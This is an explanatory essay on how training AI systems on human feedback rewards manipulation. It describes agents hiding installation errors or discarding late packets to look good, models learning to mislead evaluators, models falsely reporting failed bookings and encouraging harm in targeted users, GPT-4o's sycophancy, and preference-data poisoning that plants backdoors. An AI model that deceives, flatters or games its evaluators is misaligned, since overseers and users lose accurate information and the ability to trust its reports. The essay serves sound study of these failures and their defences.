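Scoring everything by the person's original preferences causes other problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing them. The system can also lead people to reject the preferences it is scored by. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An agent scored by that ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he hates the life once he has it.

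Shortening the agent's planning horizon rules out slow persuasion but not clickbait, which brings reward immediately and erodes users' trust in the system only later. A longer horizon would discourage clickbait but make slow persuasion worthwhile again.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases. Each one either permits influence that people may not want or makes the agent too cautious. One of the most cautious allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction, so in Bob's case the agent can only do nothing.

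The examples are invented, so they show which incentives exist but not how strongly real systems change people. The operator who saw delay held at 19 ms all day and disliked it had a good reason to change their mind. But the same equations could describe both that operator and Bob, so mathematics alone can't tell the two cases apart.

### Judging from an incomplete view

An agent can also benefit from what people can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses the run with the higher expected reward under that belief. A standard reward model trained on these choices learns how good each run looks to the evaluator, and the agent then maximises that.

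Learning from human feedback can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent gains apparent reward by making people overestimate its performance more. "Deceptive" describes the effect on people's beliefs and doesn't require intent. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up real reward to stop people from underestimating its performance. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best policy, provided the truly best policy doesn't look equally good. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

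In one example, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. If the assistant hides error messages, a trusting person may prefer a failed installation with a clean log to one with a visible error. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious person assumes that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then prints a long log to show that it did the work, although the person would rather not read it. Similarly, if a scheduler's recordings show delay only for delivered packets, it could discard late packets to look fast, or waste capacity on test packets to prove that it is fast.

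A program can account for what the evaluator can see and believes if it has a model of both. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF failed, and the program found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the evaluator's answers didn't fully determine the reward. When the answers do determine it, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors. But people's beliefs about a complex system are hard to specify, so where possible it is simpler to show the operator the missing information, such as the number of lost packets.

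### More convincing or more correct?

People under time pressure can miss mistakes even when everything is on the screen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge whether outputs from before and after training were correct. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten.

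| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the tests the evaluators thought of. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the new outputs as on the old ones.

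The story results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given any of the story. As a result, the language model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments on how plausible they sounded.

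*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* repaired one of the two story experiments, the one with the general reward model, and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but stayed near chance when the new model was trained with the old cuts. The paper doesn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, although the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. It also doesn't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

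Wen and colleagues' own control experiment supports the critique. When they rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Better-informed evaluation therefore looks like a strong remedy when somebody can check the answer. It helps less with questions of taste, such as how much throughput a shorter delay is worth.

### Training on users' approval

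Chatbot users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, which give companies free feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on such ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful approved of encouragement, and the model learned to give it.

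The researchers then changed the second task so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

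Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and tested no real ones. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit a weakness in a few users, but not how many real users have one. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. A separate program should therefore assign a network agent's questions to operators, so that the agent can't tailor a recording to the operator who will see it.

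### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in late April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

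OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It is clearer that the checks failed. The usual evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the trial. The trial relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped train the model, so it was a poor check on whether that approval was misleading. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and block future releases over behaviour problems even if user trials went well. Its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

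Research has since moved from documenting sycophancy to explaining how training increases it, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) aims to do. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the mechanism. If responses that endorse the user's view already tend to earn high rewards, the reward model learns to treat agreement as good in itself, and training produces more of it. The paper also argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, which seems too strong. Comparisons in which the agreeable answer is wrong could teach the reward model to distinguish agreement from correctness, as long as the raters know which answer is wrong.

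### Exaggerating to win a shared policy

People who share a policy can have a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose the program estimates each operator's weights, averages them and runs the best of A, B and E. If the stadium and hospital operators answer honestly, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the program runs E. If the hospital operator instead answers as if only delay mattered, with weights of (0, 1), the average moves to (0.4, 0.6).

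| | Program runs | Stadium operator's true reward | Hospital operator's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | E | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Hospital operator exaggerates | B | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The hospital operator gains 0.08 and the stadium operator loses 0.13. If the stadium operator responds by claiming to care only about throughput, the average returns to (0.5, 0.5) and the program runs E again. By then neither operator's answers are accurate, so the program couldn't use them to give each network its own policy.

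A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for combining people's preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest person can, in the worst case, make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. The proof uses an example in which someone exaggerates their interest in a feature that nobody actually cares about.

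Any completely strategyproof method, meaning one that nobody can manipulate, can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where k is the number of people giving feedback. With ten people, that is a tenth of what an ideal policy would deliver. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

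Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. Suppose a third operator, who runs an office network, puts a weight of 0.5 on throughput, so the three honest weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the hospital operator claims 0 instead of 0.2, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.43, but the median stays at 0.5. The hospital operator could only move the median by claiming a weight above 0.5, which would raise it when the operator wants it lower. But using the median can leave a minority with no influence. With two hospitals and one stadium, the median equals the hospitals' weight however much the stadium loses.

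The full method takes the median of people's weights for each feature separately. Because it has only estimates of those weights, it chooses the policy that does best in the worst plausible case. Estimation errors leave people some incentive to lie, but collecting four times as many answers from each person roughly halves it. The policy approaches the best possible average only when there are many people and each gives many answers.

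These guarantees assume that a policy can set each feature independently within some range. Radio scheduling breaks this assumption, because more throughput often means more delay. The median still works in the three-operator example, which has only one weight to settle, but an operator with five competing KPIs couldn't rely on the proof. The results also don't show how often people misreport. Other researchers have proposed paying people in ways that make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

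### Corrupted comparisons

An outsider who gains access to the data can change it directly, for instance by reversing answers. Estimates of how much corruption is needed differ widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, or 100 in every 20,000, was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model. The model learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

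Newer results are less alarming. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), corrupting 10% of the comparisons made the planted behaviour appear in 30% of tests with one model and 7% with another. Both models had learned to prefer the corrupted answer in nearly all the corrupted training pairs, so learning a false preference didn't reliably change what they wrote. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis from 2025 that found an attacker may need to add many false comparisons. The studies use different models, attacks and measures of success, so they don't establish a single level of risk.

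Percentages from large datasets are also a poor guide when an operator answers only 20 questions, because one false answer is already 5%. Good questions make each false answer more harmful. In the scheduler example, one wrong answer to "A or B?" cut the probability of the true weights, (0.8, 0.2), from 33% to 15%. A false answer to "(1, 0) or (0, 1)?", the question with the highest information gain, would cut it to 3%.

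Corrupted answers are hard to spot. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies reward models for image generators, tested detectors that look for comparisons with unusual rewards. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean comparisons, the better detector caught 8.6% of the corrupted ones. In a dataset of 9,900 clean and 100 corrupted comparisons, it would flag about 495 clean ones and about nine corrupted ones.

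Other defences accept that some labels are false and limit their effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to guarantee that training stays close to what clean data would produce. The defender doesn't need clean data or to know which labels are false, but must supply an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. The guarantee doesn't apply if the real number is higher. *TPO* (2026) describes tests of robust training in which 10% to 40% of the training labels were reversed but the validation data was clean. A real operator may not have clean validation data.

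The median offers some protection here too. If an attacker takes over one of the three operators' accounts, the median stays within the range of the two honest answers. This protection fails if the attacker controls two accounts or alters a few of everyone's answers.

### Auditing the questions

An operator can check for manipulation by logging every question, including which recordings the program showed and who answered. The log might show that the agent mostly asks the stadium operator, or avoids comparisons that could lower its reward. A separate program could also choose some pairs of recordings and assign them to people, both at random. If the reward model predicts those answers much less accurately than the rest, the answers to the agent's own questions may misrepresent what people want.

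Random checks can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. If an agent misleads 2% of users, a random sample of 20 conversations with different users has only a 33% chance of including a misled user, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. An auditor who knows which groups are likely to be susceptible should sample them separately.

Someone also has to recognise the problem. Williams and colleagues found that language models used as judges could identify open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler behaviour, such as steering users away from a booking. Random questions won't help if every recording leaves out the same information. To find a scheduler that discards late packets, for example, the auditor has to count both the packets that entered the queue and those that reached the phones.
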